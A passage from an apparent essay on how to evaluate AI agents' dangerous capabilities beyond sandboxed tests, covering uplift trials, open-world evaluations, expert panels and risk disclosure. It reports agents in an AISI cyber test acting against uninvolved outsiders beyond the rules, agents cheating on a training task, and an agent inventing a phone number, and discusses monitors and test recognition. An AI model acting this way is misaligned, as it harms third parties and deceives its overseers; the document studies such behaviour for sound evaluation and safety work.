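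A compromise range of 15% to 25% would also be overconfident. To defend it, the assessor would need evidence that the untested steps together succeed between 27% and 45% of the time, and more runs of the tested steps can't provide that evidence.

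## Testing outside the container

There are five main ways to get evidence about the tasks that a container leaves out:

| Method | What it recovers | Cost and time | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with real equipment attached | The timing, faults and quirks of real devices | The equipment itself, and runs that can't go faster than real time | The physical process and the staff |
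| Test on a live system with the owner's consent | Real configuration, users and defenders | Days or weeks of testing, after the negotiations | Other organisations, and often surprise |
| Randomised trial with people | Human skill, and how much AI adds to it | From about $10,000 to $2 million, and up to a year or more | Newer models and, usually, experts |
| Open-world evaluation | Long, untidy work and dealings with outsiders | Roughly $1,000 to $20,000 a run, over days or weeks | How often the agent would succeed |
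| Records of real use | The tasks people actually give to AI | Little, if the records already exist | Whether the work was good, and anything people don't try |

The audit's notes on why each task is missing help evaluators choose a method. If a task needs a special device, evaluators can attach the device. If it needs a bank's fraud team, they need a bank that agrees to take part. Many tasks have several such needs, and a method that meets only one of them lets evaluators test only a simplified version of the task.

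### Real equipment and consenting owners

Engineers who develop cars and aircraft often connect a real controller to a computer that simulates the rest of the machine. The computer sends the controller simulated sensor readings and responds to its commands. Evaluators could do the same with an industrial range such as Cooling Tower by replacing the imitation controllers with real ones and keeping the simulated plant. The agent would have to deal with real delays and old software, and a careless command might crash a controller. But the tank would still be simulated, so the test couldn't show whether a real one would overheat.

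Real controllers are also slow to test on. Evaluators can't speed them up, and each set of equipment handles only one run at a time. A hundred eight-hour runs on one set would take 33 days of continuous testing, plus the time to restore the devices after each run. Nobody seems to have published what it costs to test AI agents this way.

A test on a live system begins with written consent from the owner. The agreement should list the systems the agent may touch and the actions it may take, and name someone who can stop the test at any time. The owner often can't consent for everyone affected, because a company's email may run on another firm's servers and its files may contain customers' data. AISI avoided this problem in its two-week cloud exercise by attacking a copy of its own platform that held no real data.

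Asking for consent can change the result, as it probably did in the Stanford test, where the university's IT staff knew about the attack. Companies that hire human testers often tell only a few managers about the test, who can step in before the security team calls the police. The same arrangement would work for an agent, provided the evaluators afterwards tell any employees the agent deceived.

Owners may also want a say in what the evaluators publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's assessment of its research. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Evaluators should ask for similar terms before they start, since otherwise readers can't tell whether a result has been censored.

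Even with full consent, the last step of an attack usually needs a harmless stand-in. A worthless file can replace stolen data, and an account the evaluators control can replace a criminal's. In biology, low-risk materials can replace dangerous ones, as they did in Active Site's trial. A good stand-in requires the same skills as the real thing, but using one often removes an obstacle. For example, a supplier may vet customers before selling a dangerous material but not before selling a harmless one. The audit should then list the supplier's check as a separate, excluded task.

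### Trials with people

Luca Righetti helped run Active Site's laboratory trial, which found no significant benefit from AI for beginners completing the three core tasks. In a February 2026 post for METR, he writes that the trial cost $1.9 million and needed the full attention of four people for more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants before the laboratory work could begin. By comparison, he estimates that two well-known sets of biology questions, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million respectively.

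Evaluators can cheaply reuse a set of questions on every new model, whereas a trial needs new participants each time. But Righetti points out that models now beat most such question sets within months, which makes their yearly cost closer to a trial's than it looks. He considers the shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise a trial, a bigger obstacle than money. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model for the participants to use is fairly simple.

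Timing is a harder problem, because companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests, which evaluators can still run on every model. If a trial finds little uplift from a model that scores 60% on a question set, assessors have some reason to expect little uplift from other models that score about 60%, at least until the next trial. The trial provides much less reassurance about a new model that scores 90%, because nobody has tested how much a model with that score helps people in a laboratory.

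Two trials a year may still be too few at the current pace. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026. With the same delay and a new result every six months, the latest published data would be about a year old just before each update. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. Righetti suggests that a continuous trial that recruits participants as new models come out might eventually be necessary.

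He also limits the proposal to releases that a company can reverse. If a trial finds a danger in a model that runs on the company's own servers, the company can tighten its safeguards. It can't do that once people have downloaded the model, so the trial of a downloadable model would have to come before its release.

A trial can also make a model look less useful than it is, because the participants may be slow to learn how to use it and other developers may take months to build tools that make it more helpful. Righetti warns that trials of expert teams will be much harder to run than trials of beginners, because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer oversight. He thinks pilots should begin now.

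Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran only a pilot for *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, but they report that such studies are difficult to do well and can take months to plan and run.

The smaller the effect a trial has to detect, the more people it needs. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%. For a rise from 5% to 20%, it needs about 75, which is close to the size of Active Site's groups. Righetti gives 15 percentage points as an example of the larger effect that a future trial might find. A trial the size of Active Site's can therefore detect a large change, but it is too small to rule out a doubling from a low level.

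Researchers also have to allow for the possibility that AI makes people worse at a task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

### Cheaper trials on a computer

Trials cost much less when the work needs only a computer. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, estimates that testing each new model on 50 tasks would cost around $10,000 if a person with AI averages one hour per task. Experts in a field such as cybersecurity might cost ten times as much. The proposal saves money by estimating how long each task would take without AI instead of measuring it. If those estimates are twice the true time, AI will seem to help twice as much as it does.

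Becker and colleagues found that real-world measurements are difficult when programmers refuse to work without AI. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which they think further affected who took part.

In METR's November pilot, people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. The pilot avoided the refusals by giving everyone AI. Everyone had the same task, so people couldn't save their hardest jobs for the stronger model. The pilot was meant to try out the method, and METR published the result as a research note, which gets less review than its main reports.

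The design measures how much more one model helps than another, but not how much either helps compared with working without AI. An assessor could estimate that by combining the result with an older trial. If the older trial had found that Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast (1.5 × 1.8). But this requires similar people and tasks in both trials, and the estimate includes the errors of both. The pilot tested people, but it kept one of the container's main limits because it used a task whose outcome a program can measure.

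Evaluators could use the same design for tasks closer to a threat, such as finding planted faults in a copy of a company's network. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether it helps more than the last, which a company often needs to know before a release.

Very small trials can still be useful if researchers are open about the trials' weaknesses. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people tried to reproduce the computations in 20 scientific papers, with and without an agent. The agent made them significantly faster. However, all five were co-authors and knew when they were using AI, so they may have unintentionally worked harder in those sessions. The researchers released detailed session logs so that others could check. They measured speed but not accuracy, because they had no correct answers to compare the reproductions with.

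Results can also vary widely between trials. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses METR's first trial of programmers, in which AI slowed people down. It assumes that the effect of AI varies between trials as much as those of medical and economic interventions do. On that assumption, a repeat of the trial could have given anything from −55% to +193%, which includes both large speed-ups and large slowdowns. An assessor should therefore be wary of basing a threat assessment on one trial, even a well-run one.

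### Open-world evaluations

An open-world evaluation is a long task that an agent does in a real setting. Evaluators run it once or a few times and judge it by reading closely what the agent did. Kapoor and colleagues use five loose criteria to recognise one:

- The agent works in a real setting instead of a sandbox.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There is one task, or a small number of tasks.
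- People may step in when the agent gets stuck.
- The evaluation relies mainly on a detailed reading of the logs, instead of an average score.

An evaluation can count as open-world without meeting all five criteria. Anthropic's agents wrote a compiler inside a sandbox, but the evaluation still counts because it was a single long project with some human help and a qualitative assessment. The first criterion matters most for a threat assessment, and an assessor should not assume that every "open-world" result meets it.

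Kapoor and colleagues advise evaluators to state exactly what they are measuring. People disagreed sharply about the compiler partly because it was impressive as a test of long, well-defined work but much less so as a product. Some users found that it couldn't compile even the simplest program without extra setup. Threat assessors have to make the same distinction, since an attack tool may need to work only once.

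They also recommend recording when, why and how people helped. In their App Store experiment, the agent needed five interventions. Four concerned Apple's requirements or faults in the test set-up, and only one was an avoidable failure by the agent. An assessor who knew only the total would think the agent was much less independent than it was.

In another project they describe, researchers asked agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when working alone and cheated to produce a solution, but Claude Code succeeded when people guided the work. Which result is relevant depends on whether the threat model involves an agent acting alone or one working with a skilled person.

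Evaluators should do dry runs before the real attempt to find faults in the set-up. They should also report the cost, since more money often buys better results. The cost can change during a single run. The agent in the App Store experiment cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3 when it found a cheaper way to check on the app while waiting for Apple's review. Kapoor and colleagues also want evaluators to publish their logs, because nobody can read every action in a long run and outsiders may notice something the first readers missed.

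Results are hard to judge when no script can score them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests using systems in which people already judge one another's work. For instance, the official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions under the same rules as human contestants' solutions. Apple's reviewers did something similar for the app. For threats, the judges might be a bank's fraud team or a software project's maintainers, if they agree to take part.

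An organisation can also judge agents on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own tasks and none met the standard it sets for employees. The two models in the title lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities, so high benchmark scores did not ensure that a model met this standard.

Open-world evaluations have serious limits too. Nobody can repeat them exactly, and the internet keeps changing, so a later agent may succeed because someone has since published the answer. When people help the agent, it is hard to tell how much it achieved itself. Kapoor and colleagues also say that such evaluations can't rank models, because results may vary more between two runs of the same agent than between two different agents.

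### What a few runs can show

If an agent fails every one of n independent runs, the highest true success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At this rate, the agent would fail all n runs only 5% of the time. The table gives some values, with the cost of the runs at $1,000 each (about what the app cost) and at $20,000 each (about what the compiler cost):

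| Runs, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | At $1,000 a run | At $20,000 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | 63% | $3,000 | $60,000 |
| 10 | 26% | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| 30 | 10% | $30,000 | $600,000 |
| 59 | 5% | $59,000 | $1.2 million |

One failed run therefore rules out almost nothing. Ten failures in ten runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%, and an attacker whose agent succeeded at that rate would have a 95% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. To show that an agent succeeds less than 5% of the time on a task as expensive as the compiler, evaluators would have to spend a large part of what the whole laboratory trial cost.

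The runs must also be independent. If an agent attacks the same company ten times and the same email filter stops it each time, the evaluators learn little beyond how the agent fares against that filter. Attacking ten companies once each would provide better evidence about a typical victim, but every owner would have to agree.

A single success proves more than a single failure, but one success in one run is consistent with any success rate above 5%, by the same calculation.

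Small samples can also reveal a large gap between a container and reality. Suppose an agent passes 90% of its runs on a simplified task, then fails three times in a row on the real one. If the real task were no harder, this would happen only once in a thousand tries, so the simplified version is almost certainly too easy. If the agent had passed only half of its runs in the container, three failures would be much weaker evidence, because they would happen by chance one time in eight. It therefore makes sense to start outside testing with the tasks that had the highest scores in the container.

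The logs provide evidence missing from the final result. An agent that finished nine steps of a ten-step fraud and then got stuck at a CAPTCHA is much more worrying than one that never found the right supplier, though both count as failures.

### Records of real use

Companies that run AI models already have records of how people use them, and some traces are public. Researchers can study this data without the expense of building a test, and it covers whatever people actually try. But researchers have to find a measure of success in data that nobody collected for that purpose.

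In June 2026, a US export control order cut off all access to Fable 5 for 19 days. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 programmers who had used the model and compared them with 8,908 who had stayed on Opus 4.8. Most of the former Fable users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. Because the order forced all Fable users to switch at once, their own choice of model couldn't explain a change in their results.

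Hua measured the share of proposed code changes that a project accepted within a week. The share was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). The same programmers proposed about as many changes a day during the suspension as afterwards.

This need not conflict with the 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's pilot. The pilot compared Fable 5 with the older Opus 4.6 and measured progress on one demanding task. In Hua's data, nearly 93% of the group's changes were accepted even before Fable 5 came out, so there was little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95% had been accepted by the programmers who wrote them. Acceptance therefore showed mainly that programmers were satisfied with their own work, and would not show whether they had spent longer correcting a weaker model's code. Even after access returned, the group used Fable 5 for only about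 27% of its changes.

Records of conversations have a similar weakness. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists followed up on the model's answer after about a third of their requests, for instance to check or revise it. But a scientist who tries a suggestion in the lab may never tell the chatbot that it failed. For a biological threat model, such records show which steps people ask an AI about, but not whether they succeed at those steps in the lab.

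Coding sessions leave a more complete record. In February, according to METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with a coding agent to try to estimate how much the agent raised their productivity. The method gives only an upper limit, probably in part because people give agents some jobs they would never have done themselves, and the hours counted as saved on those jobs are not real savings.

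Studying a company from inside provides richer records but takes longer. Lorica reports that METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic and still did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

The main weakness of usage records for assessing threats is that ordinary users rarely attempt the harmful steps. Careful criminals can also avoid services that keep logs by running a downloaded model. If the records show no successful misuse, it may be because nobody tried, nobody noticed, or the model isn't capable of it.

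### When a test reaches outsiders

In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only the vigilance of people outside the test prevented it.

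Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model was used in 43 of the 122 runs overall, so the nine are about one in five of its runs. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents used what earlier agents had left online. Evaluators could have prevented this by running the agents in a container and resetting it after every run.

The agents were trying to complete the challenge. In some runs, a faulty instruction had led them to believe they could not solve it within the rules, but in other runs they went outside the rules even though they had what they needed. Nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before.

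The activity lasted from July 25 to July 28. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation itself. Kapoor and colleagues had a milder version of the same problem. They checked on their agent once a day and discovered only in a later review that it had given Apple an invented phone number. They now recommend having a separate agent watch the first one and report anything odd as it happens.

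A monitor can also block actions before they take effect, and METR has been testing one that checks each action separately. Blocking protects outsiders but complicates scoring. If the monitor stops a step that a real attacker would have taken, the agent hasn't failed at it, so the assessor should record that step as untested.

People outside the test should hear about it as early as possible. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple before publishing. AISI contacted the online platform involved before publishing its report, and worked with the platform to remove what the agents had left behind and inform the users the agents had approached. In both cases, the notice came after the agent had acted. If a test could plausibly affect someone who hasn't agreed to it, evaluators should know in advance whom to contact and how to stop the run.

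AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access for each test. It is also adding finer network traffic controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run. These changes are sensible, but some of the access that makes a test dangerous to outsiders also makes it realistic.

If a threat model has 50 equally important tasks and evaluators have tested 25 of them unmodified, coverage is 0.5 and the worst-case bounds are 50 percentage points apart. If ten of those 25 need the open internet and the evaluators block access to it, the tests become safer, but coverage falls to 0.3. The gap between the bounds then grows to 70 points, so the assessor knows less about the threat.

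Safety rules for testing mostly make it harder to rule out a dangerous capability, because an agent without internet access has a harder job than a real attacker's agent. An agent told never to deceive anyone is also at a disadvantage, since a criminal would give no such instruction. As these rules become stricter, a company should be more reluctant to treat a model's failure at a task as proof that the model is safe.

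Closed tests may also be easier for models to recognise. METR reported in November that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their behaviour from tests of their abilities, often because the environment looks fake. Kapoor and colleagues think this matters less for capability, because an agent that succeeds has shown the ability whether or not it knew about the test. But they told their agent it was being evaluated, and they suspect this may be why it invented the phone number.

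More access doesn't always make a test better. In earlier experiments at Prime Intellect, an AI company, research agents struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they focused too much on existing work they found online. The company removed internet access in its next test, which was reasonable for measuring originality. But the same restriction would exclude the most relevant skill from a test of attackers who only need to find and reuse a known method.

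Evaluators can often restore part of the access that a sandbox removes. Saved web pages and an approved collection of software let an agent look up information and install tools without contacting anyone. For tasks that depend on persuasion, a clerk or a software maintainer can be played by paid volunteers, who use their own judgment and can be fooled. Because they know they are in a study, they will probably be more suspicious than people at work, and they have less to lose if they make a mistake. But they have agreed to take part, so the agent can try to deceive them without harming a stranger.

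## Adjusting the risk estimate and reporting what was not measured

Once evaluators have run a few tasks both in the container and in a real setting, they can use the paired results to correct the scores of simplified tasks that they ran only in the container.

### Correcting scores with paired tests

Suppose a threat model has 50 simplified tasks, and the evaluators have also run 20 of them in their real form:

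| Result in the container | Tasks | Passed in real form |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 15 | 9 (60%) |
| Failed | 5 | 1 (20%) |

The agent passed 24 of the other 30 tasks in the container, or 80%. If its results carry over at the same rates, it would pass 60% of those 24 tasks in their real form and 20% of the six it failed. That makes 15.6 tasks, so the corrected pass rate is 52%. In general:

p = q × u + (1 − q) × v

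As before, q is the pass rate on the simplified version and p is the pass rate on the real version. The share of container passes that are also passes outside the container is u, and the share of container failures that become passes outside it is v.

A simpler method is to subtract the average drop in pass rate. The agent passed 75% of the 20 paired tasks inside and 50% outside, so the estimate for the other 30 tasks would fall from 80% to 55%. The two methods nearly agree here, but the simpler one can mislead if evaluators pair the highest-scoring tasks first, which they have good reason to do. If they had paired only the 15 tasks the agent passed inside, the average drop would be 40 points and the estimate would be 40% instead of 55%. The formula avoids this error by treating passes and failures separately. However, if the pairs included no failed tasks, evaluators would have to guess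 v.

Twenty pairs are not many. Chance alone gives the corrected rate of 52% a margin of about 20 points either way.

The correction also assumes that the unpaired tasks resemble the paired ones. They often won't, because evaluators tend to choose tasks that are cheap, quick and legal to run outside the sandbox. Results from pairs that involve an app store's reviewers are little help in predicting how a bank's fraud team would respond. It helps to draw the pairs at random within each kind of missing requirement, such as other people or special hardware, and to estimate u separately for each kind. The assessor can also hold back a few pairs and try to predict their results from the rest. If the predictions are poor, the assessor shouldn't apply the correction to the unpaired tasks.

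The right value of u also depends on the threat. On SWE-bench, for example, u is below 0.5 for an attacker who needs a maintainer's approval, but probably much closer to 1 for a criminal whose program has to work once.

None of this helps with excluded tasks, which have no container score to correct.

### Why the correction expires

A new model can change u and v even if the tasks stay the same. Suppose the next model passes all 30 unpaired tasks in the container. With the old value of u, the formula predicts that it would pass 60% of the real versions. Subtracting the old average drop from 100% gives 75%. We can't tell from the old pairs which prediction is closer, because they came from a model that failed some of these tasks.

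If the developer trained the new model in similar containers, a pass may mean less than it used to, and u would fall. If the model has become better at handling interruptions and vague instructions, u would rise. Once a model passes everything in the container, its score can't rise further, although its success outside may still be growing.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded many AI tests, asked in a call for research proposals how reliably simple measures predict complex capabilities, and how that relationship changes with a model's size and architecture. Nobody seems to have published an answer for tests run in containers.

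Evaluators can at least repeat some of the pairs with each new model. Ten tasks that the model passes in the container are enough to detect a large change in u. If u were still 60%, the model would have less than a 1% chance of passing all ten outside the container.

Results in one field can sometimes help predict results in another. Open Philanthropy expects AI systems to be better at AI research than at other kinds of research, because feedback is quick and little of the work is physical. If that is right, a model that does badly at AI research would probably do worse in a biology laboratory. This ranks the fields but doesn't give a factor for converting a score in one into a score in another.

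### A test of expert judgment

When no pairs exist, an assessor can report worst-case bounds or ask people who know the untested steps. Active Site's laboratory trial was a rare chance to check such people's judgments against a measured result.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 77 people before the results were known. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts for the share of beginners who would complete all three core tasks:

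| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Measured result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

Chance doesn't explain the missing 15 points. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size is compatible with a true difference between −9 and +6 points.

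The virologists' largest error was in estimating the success rate without AI. They expected 30% of beginners to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual rate. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn. An assessor should therefore ask experts for the success rate without AI as well as with it. If trial data or past cases exist for the rate without AI, the assessor can quickly check the expert's estimate against them to help decide how much weight to give the expert's other answers.

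Superforecasters came closest, but they still expected AI to double the success rate. The ranking of the groups is also uncertain. It comes from only one trial, and it held in more than 75%, but not all, of the samples that Parry and colleagues drew at random from their data. Assessors still have reason to consult virologists, who can say what a step requires and where it usually fails. A good forecaster can then help turn that into a probability.

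Survey respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again after learning the trial's results. 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

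This small change may be reasonable despite the large surprise, because the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and most people who could cause either are not beginners. Respondents also expected good results to change their forecasts only moderately. If a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, their median outbreak forecast would be 0.7%.

Before the second round, respondents had seen the result and one another's forecasts, and their answers now largely agreed. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, the middle half expected between 6% and 7.5% of the AI group to succeed, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back in 2025. The respondents' agreement doesn't show that their forecast is accurate, since nearly all of them had been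 wrong in the same direction the first time.

### Panels that turn test scores into risk estimates

Some researchers ask experts a more structured question: if a model can solve a particular test task, how likely is an attacker with that model to succeed? In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked this about one step of a cyberattack, creating and installing malicious software. They showed experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The fastest human team took seven minutes on the easiest task and five and a half hours on the hardest.

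Forecasters had put the attackers' chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts estimated 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. They disagreed widely, and the researchers excluded two people who had misread the question. Each task got only 15 minutes of a two-hour workshop, so these figures are best read as results from a trial of the method.

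In December, a larger project by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. For one kind, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, nine experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people make estimates alone, discuss them and then revise them. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the method in full, says this format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

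The experts also estimated the chance of each step assuming the previous one had succeeded, which makes it valid to multiply the estimates.

But the project inherits sandboxability bias from its tests. It had no benchmark for social engineering, so the experts judged steps that involve it from an AI model's performance on hacking tasks. This affects one of the main results, the estimate that AI helps attackers most with three stages of an attack. One of these stages is getting into the victim's network, which criminals often do by deceiving an employee. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the missing benchmark and recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions.

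The panel's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, diverged more as the test tasks became harder. Experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. For some of the nine, the width of the ranges they gave had almost no relationship to how far their answers were from the group's average, although one would expect wider ranges for answers further from it. An assessor who averages a panel's answers loses this information.

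In the four-step plan described earlier, the agent completes the two tested steps 56% of the time. Suppose five experts estimate its chance of completing the other two steps at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. The average estimate is 27%, which gives the whole plan a 15% chance of success, but the individual estimates give chances from 3% to 34%. If the developer has promised stronger safeguards above 10%, two of the experts' estimates put the model below the threshold and three put it above. The assessment should report that split and each expert's reasons.

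Because panels are slow and expensive, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate the experts for the other eight attacks. On the ransomware attack, which had both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and they expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also studies language models as a substitute for expert panels. Simulated experts may be useful for a first draft, but an assessor who relies on them risks a range that is too low and too narrow.

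Panels do have one clear advantage over trials, because they can estimate what a higher score would mean before any model reaches it, while trials can measure only existing models. The estimate is worth checking as soon as a model reaches that score.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic's models

METR's reports on Anthropic's models show how an evaluator can report a result when its tests cannot establish the limit of a model's abilities. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that METR had not seen any public model solve. METR said that these tasks could not set an upper limit, and that it would need more hard tasks to set one by testing alone.

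METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. These observations are useful because long projects depend more on interpreting instructions and choosing good measures than clearly defined tasks do. But they came from few tasks, and METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

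An evaluator can also report a lower limit. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Reporting a lower limit is more honest than giving a single figure that the test suite could not support.

As METR ran out of tests, it relied more on information from the developer. For Mythos 5.1, in September, METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and used its own tests as a supplement. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again used a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher, and a test of how fast the model could make a training program run. METR found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers and thought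 it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

Interviews can cover work that containerized evaluations leave out. Anthropic's researchers use these models on real projects with colleagues, shared computers and unclear goals, and nobody outside the company can observe that use. But the researchers work for the company that wants to release the model. Asking them about particular events, such as the last project on which the model failed and why, probably produces better evidence than asking about its general ability. The 212 scores are less useful for assessing excluded tasks, because any number of benchmarks can omit the same ones.

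The evaluator's independence also matters. METR accepted no payment for these evaluations and wrote the first drafts, but Anthropic could review and edit the summaries before METR approved the final text. In its evaluation of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) stated that it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or to assess the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended). Without that statement, a reader could easily take the evaluation as approval of both.

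### A low risk that depends on weak capabilities

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had less faith in the safeguards and in Anthropic's training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

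The reason for their agreement matters more to an assessor than the agreement itself. If the risk is low because a model can't do enough damage, the conclusion is only as reliable as the capability tests. A task missing from the test suite would matter much less if the conclusion rested instead on a safeguard that blocked harmful actions whatever the model could do.

Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibilities that models have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, that they recognise tests more often than it believes, and that capabilities change suddenly as models grow. Each of these would also make the true risk higher than the report states. When all the known errors would make the estimate too low, the assessor should raise it or extend the upper end of the range.

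The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Evidence from outside the container led Anthropic to raise its risk estimate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because reports of how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. In a simplified test of running an online influence campaign, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of concern. Anthropic rightly called the result inconclusive, because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and its targets were simulated people. It should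 now try the test on human volunteers, because the result will otherwise remain inconclusive for every later model.

### What the rules require

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for rigorous evaluations of the most capable models. Rigour includes external validity, which means that results should be a usable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The code doesn't set a minimum coverage, so a company has to make its own case that a container test meets this standard.

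California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Anthropic has a compliance framework that covers both the California law and the EU code. Its separate Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to testing models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the findings.

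The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to paired testing. It combines automated tests that the company can run often with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, meant to check the automated results. If companies published results from both kinds of test for the same tasks, outsiders could calculate u.

If evaluators must address external validity but don't have to report a number, they can easily meet the requirement with a paragraph about limitations. A short, standard disclosure would give readers more information.

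### A model disclosure

Here is one for the invoice fraud example, with a fraudster who works alone. As before, the agent passed all four unsimplified tasks and two of the three simplified ones. Suppose the task it failed was convincing the helpful version of the simulated clerk, which counts as a real failure under the direction rule.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Tasks left out | Evaluators tested four of ten tasks as they are (coverage 0.4, or 0.21 weighted by importance) and three in simplified form. They did not test the confirmation call, opening a bank account or moving the money. The plan collapses if any of these fails. |
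| Likely direction | The pass rate of 86% on the tested tasks is probably too high for a fraudster working alone. A gang with people to make the call and handle the money would depend much less on the missing tasks. |
| Range | The agent would pass between four and nine of the ten real tasks. Five bank investigators put its chance of completing the three missing tasks at 2% to 30%. The chance that the whole fraud succeeds is therefore at most about 30%, if the investigators are right, and could be close to zero. |
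| Next test | Before the next model release, 30 volunteers who work in accounts departments will take the confirmation call. If the agent convinces more than three, the evaluators will ask the investigators for new estimates. |

The disclosure fits in four rows and requires no confidential information about how to commit the fraud. Companies are most likely to resist the last row, because there they must commit in advance to a result that would change their minds.

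### Signs of an overconfident assessment

A reader who has only the published assessment can still look for several warning signs:

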